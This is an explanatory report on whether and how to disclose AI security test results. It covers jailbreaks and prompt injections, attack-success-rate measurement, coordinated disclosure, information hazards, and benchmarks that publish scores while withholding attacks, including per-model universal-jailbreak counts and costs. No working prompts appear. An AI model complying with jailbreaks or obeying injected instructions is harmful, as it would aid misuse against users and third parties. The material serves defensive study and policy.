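# Disclosure of AI security test results: public, selective and private access

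## What is an AI security test result, and who can see it?

Security testing of an AI system means trying to make the system do things its developer has tried to prevent. The developer, the company that trains the model and offers it to others, does much of this testing. Outside evaluators, government institutes and independent researchers do the rest. A test may produce a score, transcripts and sometimes working instructions for misuse. The developer can publish a result, share it with a chosen group or keep it private, and different parts of one result are often handled differently.

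Testers attack a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help or falling under a stranger's control. Refusal training teaches the model to turn certain requests down, filters check what goes in and comes out, and monitoring looks for signs of misuse. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), separates attacks by who mounts them. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whose input gets the model to produce what its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. (NIST's full name for this is indirect prompt injection, because the agency also counts some attacks by users as injections.)

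Much of this work is called red-teaming, a term AI testers borrowed from cybersecurity, which took it from military war games. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues summarise most generative AI exercises in four steps: gathering critical thinkers, giving them access to the system, having them draw out bad behaviour, and using the evidence to fix that model and test the next one.

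Suppose a library installs an AI assistant that may discuss any book in the catalogue but must never give away an ending. Testers try once to make it reveal the ending of each of 100 books, and they succeed with four. The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed, is 4 per cent. All four books are among the 20 crime novels tested, so the rate is 20 per cent for crime novels and zero for other books. The testers also plant a reader's review containing a hidden instruction to reveal the ending. This is a prompt injection test, and they calculate its success rate separately.

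Even the plain 4 per cent figure depends on how the tester counts successes. Suppose the assistant has a one-in-five chance of revealing the ending of each crime novel on any try, regardless of earlier tries. The chance of at least one success in k tries is then 1 − (1 − 0.2)^k, or 89 per cent for ten tries. A tester who allows ten tries per book, and counts a book as lost if any of them works, would expect to lose about 18 of the 20 crime novels and would report 18 per cent for the whole list, even though the assistant is the same.

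In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published study that reported success rates of 89 per cent for its own jailbreak method and 31 per cent for an older one. The researchers had drawn 392 answers per request for their own method and picked the most promising, but had scored only one answer per request for the older method. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98 per cent of the time. The newer method may still be better, but those two figures aren't enough to tell. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the released code.

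### The parts of a result

The library's result has at least eight parts, and whoever holds it can release some parts without the others. In the table, "defender" means anyone with a system to protect: the developer's security staff, another developer, or a company that has built a product on the model.

| Part of the result | What a user learns | What an investor learns | What a defender learns | What an attacker learns |
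|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Someone looked for this kind of failure | The company spends something on testing | Findings may exist that are worth asking for | Next to nothing |
| Overall score | Rough odds of failure, if the counting rule comes with it | A figure to set against competitors, with care | Whether a new safeguard changed anything | Whether the target looks easy |
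| Scores by type of harm | Whether the weak spot touches their own use | Which kinds of lawsuit or lost business to worry about | Where to work first | Where to push first |
| Method | How far to trust the score | Whether two companies' scores are comparable | Enough to run a similar test | A general approach, which a skilled person might rebuild |
| Exact attacks | Little they can use | Little they can use | Inputs for checking their own system and any repair | Something to copy for as long as it works |
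| The model's outputs | What a failure looks like in practice | How bad a headline could be | Evidence for checking how the testers scored | The harmful content itself, if the output contains any |
| The fix | Whether the problem remains and what to do about it | How fast and at what cost the company repairs things | A measure to copy | What now stands in the way |
| Full test history | Whether the published score is typical or the best of many | How long the company has known of a weakness | Which defences held and which gave way | Which approaches came close |

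Users and attackers mostly want different rows. A patron deciding whether to ask the library's assistant about a thriller needs the 20 per cent figure but not the four requests that worked. Defenders are harder to separate from attackers, because both want the exact attacks in order to run them. How much harm publishing the attacks causes is a separate and disputed question.

Developers usually publish the public parts of their test results in a system card, the document that accompanies a model and reports its tests and safeguards. Early practice was uneven. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude, and found specific public examples of bad behaviour for only three. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one exercise, while only some examples from the other two were made public. Where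 the model was already in public use, or the subject was national security, the organisers withheld specifics as too sensitive. They often also left out details of the fix, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the developer had dealt with the problem.

None of the six gave a complete account of what the testing had cost. Feffer and colleagues consider that information fairly safe to publish, and it would help outsiders who want to plan their own tests. They also want organisers to name the risk areas they knowingly left untested. These omissions belong in the description of the method and are easy to overlook. For example, if nobody put a poem on the list, the library's 4 per cent does not cover poetry.

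### Public, selective and private access

Access to part of a result is public when anyone can read that part. Access is selective when the holder shares the part only with a chosen group, such as other developers, a government institute, or business customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Access is private when the part stays with the developer, or with the developer and the person who found the flaw. A researcher who reports flaws through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding them, may have to agree to secrecy.

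A company can choose public, selective or private access for each part of a test result. The company behind the library's assistant could publish both the 4 per cent and the 20 per cent figures on its website, share the four successful requests with two other firms whose assistants run on the same model, and keep the records of earlier test rounds private. Whether it has disclosed its test depends on which part is meant.

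Access also changes over time. The company might release the four requests a year later, after retiring the model. Feffer and colleagues ask test organisers to decide who will have access to the reports, when and why, and to justify anything they withhold or delay. Lee (2024) pointed out in *No Safety Without Standards* that developers without firm disclosure standards decide these things at their own discretion.

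### Coordinated disclosure in ordinary software

Software companies and security researchers have faced the same choice about whether to disclose flaws for decades. Announcing a flaw alerts potential attackers as well as users, but keeping it secret leaves users exposed to anyone who finds it independently. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the party that can fix the flaw, and the public learns of it after a fix or a deadline.

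The organisation most closely associated with the practice, the Computer Emergency Response Team, was set up after a single incident. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-replicating program, invaded many defence and research computers. According to a history in Communications of the ACM, Scherlis and Squires, who had been involved in the response, sent the head of DARPA, the US defence research agency, a confidential memo asking for a team on duty around the clock. The team began work on 14 November at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Announcing it a month later, DARPA (1988) argued that computers and networks had become too varied for any single organisation to have all the necessary expertise. The team was to connect experts, affected users and government authorities in an emergency, and to act as a focal point for finding and repairing security flaws. Its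 coordination centre, CERT/CC, says in its *CERT Guide to CVD* that it has coordinated software disclosures since 1988.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program that opens documents reports it to the vendor, or to CERT/CC if a third party is needed. The vendor verifies the report and ranks it against others. The finding stays private under an embargo while the vendor writes and tests a fix. During the embargo, CERT/CC alerts downstream vendors, whose own products include the program, and if possible gives them the patch before the flaw is made public. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* also provides for a CVE ID, an identifier from the shared list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name. A public advisory then describes the flaw and the fix, but users remain exposed until they install the fix.

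CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as a process in which participants repeatedly ask what to do with what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else who needs to be told.

An embargo without a deadline would let a slow vendor keep a flaw secret indefinitely. On 9 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) introduced a rule that it would publish flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists, and its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the same period. CERT/CC can change the date if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the fix requires a change to an established standard. It may also publish sooner if the vendor ignores the report or acts in bad faith. Long embargoes are risky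 too, because a leak becomes more likely with each week and each additional party involved.

Long before AI red-teaming, the 2000 policy also treated the parts of a finding differently. CERT/CC would publish the flaw but, Government Technology reported at the time, would continue to withhold exploits, meaning sample code that shows how to take advantage of it.

### Where AI flaws differ

The AI field adopted little of this at first. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) described the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc, with no structured process for disclosing a flaw or dealing with it. One problem is that AI flaws don't fit the procedure very well.

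A flaw in a language model may have no complete fix. The maker of a document program can usually find the faulty code and replace it. A language model receives its instructions and the text it reads through the same channel, which makes prompt injection possible, and NIST warns that current defences do not give full protection. It advises people who build on these models to assume that injections can happen and to limit what the model can reach. A developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but that may stop the reported attack and miss a similar one. A policy of disclosing "after the fix" then has no clear date. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would still apply, since it does not depend on a patch, but the advisory might have no remedy to offer, and the CERT guide cautions that a warning without a course of action can favour the attacker. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download,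 are harder still to fix because the developer cannot recall or centrally repair the copies.

A flaw may also affect systems well beyond the model where it was found. Ordinary programs can share flaws through common components, and CERT/CC has long handled cases involving many vendors. But an attack on one AI model can also work on a model that another company trained, so a list of who uses which component won't show everyone at risk. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel observe that researchers often tell only one developer. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to every affected party and tell the public after a delay. A similar platform, FLARE-AI, now exists. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, it lets anyone file a standard report on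 an AI flaw and send it to developers, government agencies or CERT/CC, whose staff can look for the same weakness in other vendors' products. Developers still decide whether to act on the reports they receive.

Whether a jailbreak has been fixed can be a matter of degree. A tester can normally prove that a software flaw exists, whatever its severity, by triggering it once, and can show that a patch works by failing to trigger it again. But a jailbreak may work on four requests in a hundred before a repair and on one in a hundred after it. Longpre and Appel want flaw reports to state how often the bad output appears, which gives the parties a figure to discuss. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because a person or an automated system has to judge each answer and can make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail on exactly half of all attacks,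 and an automated judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. Because its mistakes skew in different directions on the two systems, it scores one at 60 per cent and the other at 46, so anyone comparing the published scores would see a difference that doesn't exist.

A score of zero does not prove that a system is secure. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats a red-teaming result as a snapshot under particular conditions, which can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that there are none. NIST adds that a test may underestimate what people with more time, money or luck could do.

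### What developers, users and investors want

Developers want time to repair a flaw before outsiders hear about it. CSET mentions two other reasons for withholding results, proprietary data and the security risk of revealing how a company checks its software for weaknesses. But developers also want credit for testing, so few want to disclose nothing. Users want to know whether the product is safe for their purposes and whether they need to do anything themselves. Business customers need more detail than home users because they have their own systems to defend. Investors care about what a weakness could cost the company in lost contracts, lawsuits or a late launch, and mostly don't need the technical details. Their interests also differ, since a current shareholder may dread a headline that a prospective buyer would want to see.

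## Does publishing an attack help attackers more than defenders?

Attackers and defenders can both use a published attack, and who gains more depends largely on what attackers already knew and whether anyone can fix the flaw. Economists have measured some of these effects for ordinary software, but the argument about AI still rests mostly on theory and analogy.

### How true information can do harm

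Much of the vocabulary in the case for caution about publishing comes from *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011). It defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. The paper catalogues such harms but does not try to estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

Several of Bostrom's categories of information hazard apply to AI security tests. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an AI test, these details include the exact attacks and any dangerous answers the model gave. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be enough for a well-prepared person even without the details. Bostrom adds that merely showing something is possible can prompt others to attempt it. A red-teaming report may therefore carry an idea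 hazard even after its editors have removed every working prompt.

Information that is already public can still create an attention hazard, meaning that drawing attention to it helps attackers. An adversary has to search through many ways to do harm to find the effective ones, and a defender's list of the worst weaknesses shortens that search. By this reasoning, even a table of scores by type of harm helps attackers a little by showing them where to start, though usually much less than a working attack would.

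Bostrom also describes an enemy hazard, in which an opponent grows stronger by obtaining information. His main example is military research, in which a country invents a weapon, the plans leak, and the country then has to face that weapon. Security testing can create a similar hazard, because a developer that pays for thousands of successful attacks on its model creates a new collection that someone may steal or leak. Keeping the collection private reduces this risk but does not remove it.

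Bostrom nonetheless thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh the harms. Clumsy suppression can also backfire. The memoir *Spycatcher*, which he calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it, and an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. A developer that withholds an attack for safety reasons may use the same reasons to withhold a score that is merely embarrassing.

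Disclosing only part of a finding can sometimes do harm, and disclosing more may then help. Suppose a developer announces that testers have found a serious jailbreak but gives no details. Attackers now know that the jailbreak is worth looking for, but customers can't tell whether it affects them or what to do about it.

### When publication favours attackers

Published research can assist misuse, but it can also help people protect themselves against it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2019) examine what determines which effect is larger. They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication adds most to the danger when potential attackers are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the research but not to have discovered it themselves.

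How many people can use a published AI attack depends on what the researcher publishes. Almost anyone can paste in a prompt that works as written, but fewer people can build an attack from a general description. The model's answer may also be only one step towards harm. Someone with instructions for a dangerous experiment still needs materials and laboratory skill, whereas a scammer can send a fraudulent email at once.

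To judge how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether it brings more people to work on the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread that solution to everyone exposed. Fixes for ordinary software are usually easy to spread because vendors can distribute a patch over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the AI community had borrowed its ideas about openness from the debate over disclosing software flaws. They argue that disclosing those flaws often favours defence, but that the same cannot be assumed for AI research. Some uses of AI exploit people and institutions, and a patch can't stop listeners from being fooled by a cloned voice.

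This framework was written for AI research in general, before today's chatbots, and includes no measurements. Applied to current attacks, it shows a difference between jailbreaks and prompt injections. A public warning about a prompt injection reaches the users at risk, who can protect themselves, for example by not letting an assistant open email from strangers. Someone harmed through a jailbreak may never have used the model and has nothing to install or switch off. The defenders who can use a published jailbreak are mainly developers and companies with products built on the model, and a researcher can often reach them privately.

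### The case for publishing

People who favour publication usually argue that attackers may already know about the attack, in which case secrecy keeps the information only from defenders. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents a game-theoretic model of software vendors, their users and a hacker. A vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, and each user decides whether the protection is worth the effort of installing it. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search with little effort for a zero-day, a flaw for which the vendor has not yet released a fix. If searching takes a lot of effort, the hacker might never have found the flaw, and the update reveals it while some users remain unprotected.

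Secrecy also reduces the pressure on developers to fix flaws, because a company whose customers do not know about a flaw can put more profitable work first. It also keeps defenders from preparing. If a hospital knew that the model behind its appointment system was vulnerable, it might restrict what the model can do or stop using it for a few weeks.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe the experience behind this position and ask how much of it applies to AI. Security by obscurity means relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the system, and security researchers have since extended the principle to computers generally. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder,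 but they object to making secrecy the main protection because it is risky and creates a false sense of security. They also argue that secrecy weakens designs over time because outsiders cannot find the mistakes and other designers cannot learn from them.

The principle applies less directly to a jailbreak than to a cipher. A cipher's design can be public because its security rests on a secret key, which the owner can replace if it leaks. With an unpatched jailbreak, the secret is the weakness itself. Hall and colleagues reply that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, whichever attack a researcher found, and that a malicious person may also find it. That is a good reason to repair the system, but it does not show that publishing the attack before the repair is safe, and they do not claim that it does. In the conference version of the paper, they report a widely held belief among security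 researchers that disclosure should happen in stages, with the public told last.

Their best example of useful publicity concerns anonymous data. Organisations used to release sensitive records after removing names, and they largely ignored doubts about the practice. Then researchers showed that they could identify people in data from AOL, Netflix and population registers, which changed practice in industry and research. The publicity prevented later mistakes but did much less for people whose data had already been released, because nobody could take it back.

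Hall and colleagues also answer common objections to openness. Some companies say it would expose trade secrets and discourage innovation. Hall and colleagues reply that security companies heard the same warning, and that a trend towards transparency does not appear to have crippled their industry. To those who fear misuse, they cite encrypted messaging and Tor, an anonymity network, which security researchers defended because the functions criminals use also protect dissidents and journalists. This comparison is weaker for attacks, because an encryption tool protects its ordinary users every day, while a jailbreak's main legitimate use is in testing, by a much smaller group. Hall and colleagues themselves say that the parallels are limited and that the judgement depends on context. To the objection about the fast pace of AI development, they reply that security engineers learned to slow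 down after products they had rushed out failed.

The paper relies on historical evidence and includes no experiments or new data. Hall and colleagues also name problems that computer security has not faced in the same form. The people affected by an AI flaw may be hard to identify, because the flaw may expose someone whose data was used in training. They cite a suggestion that the AI field should learn from biosecurity, where vulnerabilities are similarly hard to fix, rather than from computer security.

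### What happened with software flaws

One version of this problem that economists have studied in detail is how long a vendor should have before the public learns of a flaw. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models a vendor that decides when to release a patch and a social planner, representing a body such as CERT/CC, that sets a protected period before disclosure. The vendor pays for the patch, but its customers suffer much of the harm from delay, so it tends to release the patch later than would be best for society. The planner can speed up the release by shortening the protected period.

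The model gives little support to the idea that vendors always need more time, because a longer protected period does not necessarily produce a better patch. Workarounds, measures that users can take before a patch exists, give the planner more leverage and favour a shorter period. But when some users can protect themselves, the others may end up worse off. For example, a large company may be able to put its own filter in front of a vulnerable AI model, while a small charity using the same model may not.

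In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to study how vendors respond to disclosure. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors of open-source software patched faster than others, and severe flaws received patches sooner. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC's contacts with vendors and its technical analysis may explain the difference. If so, a competent coordinator can speed repairs in addition to the effect of publicity.

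In the working paper *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) found that vendors responded quickly to instant disclosure, but that disclosure also increased the frequency of attacks. Publication therefore tends to shorten the period of danger but make attacks more frequent during it.

The finding about speed is disputed. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long flaws survived without a patch, using data from 2001 to 2003 that the same group had made available. The curves went against the popular belief that publicity gets vendors to act sooner. But such a plot does not adjust for other differences between flaws that became public early and those that did not. If the early ones were also harder to fix, they would survive longer even if publicity helped. A statistical model can adjust for recorded differences such as severity,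 but not for difficulties that nobody recorded, so the 29-day figure is better treated as an uncertain estimate.

In a press release carried by TMCnet (2020), Kenna Security, which sells tools for managing software vulnerabilities, and the Cyentia Institute described their analysis of 473 flaws with public exploits. They reported that releasing an exploit before a patch was available did not create a sense of urgency among companies to fix the problem. Kenna had a commercial interest in the subject, and a press release is weak evidence. Still, the finding is compatible with that of Arora and colleagues, because announcing a flaw and publishing code that exploits it are different acts. Vendors may react to the announcement, in which case publishing the code adds danger without adding much pressure. CERT/CC's 2000 rule of publishing flaws but withholding exploits is consistent with both findings.

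### A worked example

Publishing a flaw can get it fixed sooner but make it more harmful until then, as in this example with invented numbers. A flaw that few people know about causes 1 unit of harm a day, and a public, unfixed flaw causes 10. All harm stops when the flaw is fixed. If a researcher publishes at once, the developer hurries and fixes the flaw in 20 days. If the researcher keeps the flaw private but sets a deadline, the developer takes 60 days and meets it. Without a deadline, the developer takes 120 days.

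| Policy | Days until the fix | Total harm if few attackers know | Total harm if attackers already know |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Publish at once | 20 | 20 × 10 = 200 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Private, with a deadline | 60 | 60 × 1 = 60 | 60 × 10 = 600 |
| Private, no deadline | 120 | 120 × 1 = 120 | 120 × 10 = 1,200 |

The deadline is the best policy and immediate publication the worst if few attackers know about the attack. If attackers already know, the harm is 10 a day whatever the researcher does, so the best policy is the one that gets the attack fixed fastest.

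The researcher usually cannot be sure whether attackers already know about the flaw. If p is the probability that they do, the expected harm under the deadline is 60(1 − p) + 600p, or 60 + 540p. The harm from immediate publication is 200 either way, so publishing at once does less expected harm when p is above about 0.26. With these numbers, a researcher who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that attackers know about the flaw should publish at once, even though the attackers probably don't know about it.

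The deadline also has to get the developer to finish the fix in time. Suppose the developer misses it, the researcher publishes on day 60 as promised, and the fix takes another 20 days. The total harm is then 60 + 200 = 260, which is worse than publishing on the first day and more than twice the total with no deadline. A researcher could avoid that harm by extending the deadline every time, but developers would soon learn to ignore it.

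The result depends heavily on how much publicity speeds up the repair. The example assumes that publicity saves 100 days compared with having no deadline. If it saved only the 29 days that Arora and colleagues estimated, the fix would arrive on day 91, and the total harm would be 910 with immediate publication and 120 with silence. If attackers already knew about the flaw, publication would still do less harm than silence (910 against 1,200), but by a much smaller margin than in the example.

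### When there is no fix

If the software example is changed so that no fix is possible, as with an open-weight model, a flaw that stays obscure causes 365 units of harm over a year and a public one causes 3,650. Publication cannot speed up a repair that will never reach the existing copies, so the main argument for it in the original example no longer applies.

However, attackers may discover the flaw themselves before the year ends. If they do so on day 100, the total is 100 + 265 × 10 = 2,750. This is 900 units less than with immediate publication, or 9 units less for each day of delay. The delay helps more if people use it, for instance to move to a safer model.

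Publication can still help if users have some way to protect themselves. Suppose a public warning that includes the attack leads them to add filters and limit what the model can reach, and this cuts the harm from 10 units a day to 4. The year's total harm is then 1,460 units. That is far more than the 365 units if the flaw stays obscure, but less than the 2,750 if attackers find it on day 100 and nobody has prepared. The warning reduces total harm if attackers would otherwise have found the flaw before about day 243.

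These sums combine the effects of publishing the warning and the attack, but a warning can be published without the attack. If users can take the same precautions after reading a general description, publishing the exact prompt adds danger but no protection. The added danger may be small, because capable attackers who have a model's parameters can retrain it to refuse less, so a published prompt may save them little effort. The prompt is more useful to novices who would not know how to retrain a model.

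### How little the AI evidence settles

For AI, the numbers in such a calculation are mostly guesses. Nobody seems to have studied jailbreaks or prompt injections the way researchers have studied software flaws, by taking a large set of them, recording when developers and the public learned of each, and counting attacks before and after. The evidence therefore doesn't support claims that published jailbreaks have caused a great deal of misuse, or almost none.

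Misuse is hard to trace to a publication. An incident report may show that a criminal used a jailbreak but not where it came from. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can search its logs for a published prompt, but some matches will come from curious users or researchers repeating the test. When an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer, the developer has no logs to search.

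Time to fix is easier to study. An outsider could run a published attack against a model every week and record when its success rate falls. They would have to decide how low the rate must fall to count as a fix. They would also have to test close variations of the attack, because a defence that works only against the published text doesn't protect users from people who learn from it.

The software figures are a poor substitute for data on AI. A developer can put a new filter in front of a hosted model without waiting for customers to install anything, so some AI repairs should be faster than a software patch. Other weaknesses may survive several rounds of retraining. The average of 29 days saved was estimated from software flaws more than twenty years ago, and it could be too high or too low for AI.

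### Five tests for a disclosure decision

The theory and the software evidence support asking a set of questions before anyone publishes an attack. The answers apply to the exact attack and may differ for a score or a warning. Benchmark organisers such as MLCommons also apply their own release criteria.

| Test | What to find out | Favours publishing the attack | Favours withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
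| Severity | How much harm could one success cause, and can anyone undo it? | Small or reversible harm | Deaths or other irreversible harm |
| Patchability | Can someone fix the flaw, and will the fix reach everyone exposed? | A tested fix is in place, or publicity would bring one quickly | No fix, or many copies that will never receive it |
| Transfer | Does the attack work on other companies' models? | It affects one system | It works on several, and some developers don't know |
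| Prior knowledge | Do attackers have it, or could they find it cheaply? | It is already circulating | It took rare skill or access to find |
| Skill saved | How much work does the text spare an attacker? | Little, because the hard steps remain | A great deal, because a novice can copy it |

Unlike changes in the other tests, making every harm in the worked example a hundred times larger would leave the policies in the same order. Severity still matters because some benefits of publication, such as helping researchers or letting outsiders check a developer's claims, do not grow with the danger. These benefits may justify publishing an attack that makes a model swear, but they are much less likely to justify publishing one that helps someone make a weapon, where a wrong guess about prior knowledge could also lead to deaths.

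When an attack also works on other companies' models, coordinating disclosure with only one company can leave the others exposed. Suppose five developers' models share a flaw, and a researcher tells only one developer, then publishes once that developer has fixed its model. If the other four each need 20 days to fix theirs, and each unfixed model causes 10 units of harm a day, publication causes 800 units of harm. Before publishing, the researcher should test other models, within the law and the models' terms of use, and find a way to notify the other developers.

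Attackers' prior knowledge is the hardest factor to judge because successful attackers rarely reveal themselves. One clue is how easily testers found the flaw. Attackers could probably find an attack that three teams discovered separately within a day. They are less likely to find one that took an expert six months and required access that outsiders don't have. A record of how long the search took is useful evidence because developers may be tempted to call every attack obscure, while researchers who want to publish may be tempted to call it obvious.

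The tests support quick publication for the library assistant that gives away the endings of crime novels, because the harm is slight and readers can protect themselves by not asking. A prompt injection that makes several companies' assistants leak private email requires more care. The researcher could tell all the developers privately and set a deadline, then publish a warning with precautions but hold back the exact text of the injection until the repairs have had time to work. If criminals start using the attack in the meantime, waiting protects fewer people and the warning should come sooner.

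A universal jailbreak is one that works across most harmful requests in a domain. If someone finds one that gets an open-weight model to give serious help with biological weapons, there are strong reasons against publishing it, because the potential harm is severe and copies of the model that people have already downloaded can't be reliably patched. The finder can still tell the public that the model's safeguards fail in this area, which anyone choosing a model needs to know. That announcement may attract attackers, but it gives a novice nothing to copy. The finder can share the exact prompts with the people building the next model, who can use them to improve it before release.

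## How can a benchmark publish scores without publishing its attacks?

The organisers of a security benchmark run the same attacks on many models, so they accumulate attacks that work on several companies' products. If they publish these attacks, attackers can copy them and developers can train their next models on them. Publishing only the scores means everyone else has to take the results partly on trust. Two benchmarks released in 2026 withhold their prompts but differ in how much else they publish. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July. MLCommons, whose contributors come from industry, universities and civil society, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Benchmark in October.

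### How MLCommons measures resilience

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report results for eight open-weight models from seven companies in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They ranked the candidates by recent downloads from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, and took at most one model per company in each of two size classes. This fixed procedure leaves the organisers little room to favour a company.

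The test starts with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. Each model receives the requests in plain form and again as jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues used only known jailbreaks. They implemented twelve but counted eleven, because of a limitation in their evaluator, a group of language models that judges whether each answer is unsafe.

The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

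Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Across all eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent for plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. These models may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the altered requests or learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, and the evaluator may have misread some answers. Maple and colleagues say their results don't show which of these explanations apply.

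The gap between a model's rates of unsafe answers with and without an attack can be misleading on its own. A model that gives unsafe answers to 30 per cent of requests in both conditions has a gap of zero. Another model that goes from 1 per cent to 11 per cent under attack has a gap of ten points, although it is safer in both conditions. MLCommons therefore also grades each model by dividing its rate of unsafe answers under attack by that of a reference model. A model with half the reference rate or less gets "Very Good", and one with three times the rate or more gets "Poor".

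### What MLCommons withholds, and why

| Who has access | Material |
|---|---|
| The public, for each model | Its name, overall grades and Resilience Gap |
| The public, for the method | How MLCommons chose the models and requests, the scoring rules, the stages of evaluation and the evaluator's measured error rates |
| The public, but only as averages over all eight models | Results by hazard and by category of attack |
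| Authorised auditors and researchers only | The attacks and their code, the altered requests, the models' answers, the human labels, the evaluator's configuration and each model's detailed results |

Pooling the results by hazard hides where each model is weak. Suppose a benchmark covers two models and two hazards, weapons and hate, and every published average is a 10 per cent failure rate. Both models may fail 10 per cent of the time on each hazard, or one may fail 20 per cent of the time on weapons and never on hate, while the other does the reverse. The averages fit both cases, so neither an attacker nor a customer can tell which model is weaker on weapons. A charity choosing a model for a helpline, for example, would want to know how each one handles requests about self-harm, but an average over eight models doesn't show that.

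Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible, because nobody can recall a published result. They judged each one by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than its typical harm. For each hazard, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether the content had a lawful use. They also considered how skilled the likely attackers were, and whether those attackers mainly lacked information or material resources.

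Indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation received the closest scrutiny of any hazards. For indiscriminate weapons, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average score over all models. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that scores for individual models would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future releases.

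MLCommons has not yet published models' scores for individual hazards because they are too imprecise. At the suggestion of a member organisation, it adopted a rule that it will publish such a score only with a margin of error. Version 1.0 of the benchmark cannot meet this condition for any hazard, partly because the evaluator makes too many mistakes and gives only yes-or-no judgments. The samples are also small, with only 24 plain requests per hazard. If a model gives two unsafe answers to these, its measured rate is 8 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 26 per cent, before any allowance for the evaluator's mistakes. Even the published averages can rest on very few unsafe answers. The rate for plain requests about violent crime, 1.56 per cent, works out at three unsafe answers out of 192.

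### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI publishes more detail about each model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four hosted models on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. Their toolkit combines known techniques into candidate jailbreaks. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose.

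Testing every candidate on every request would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They tested the remaining candidates on 24 more requests, then on the full set of 72. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the full set in any one domain.

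| Model and developer | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

In its simplest form, the cost measure divides the price of testing one candidate by the share of candidates that work. About one random candidate in 16 worked on Grok 4.5, so at a hypothetical $4 per test, an attacker would spend about $64 on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues' full calculation also corrects for candidates that largely duplicate each other. They report that other ways of calculating the cost change the dollar figures but not the ranking of the models.

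The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, because the testers found nothing for the other two models. If more than about 3 in 1,000 random candidates worked on a model, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of 1,000 failures in a row. A longer search that still found nothing would raise the bound, so it depends on how long the testers searched as well as on the model. The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the strongest models.

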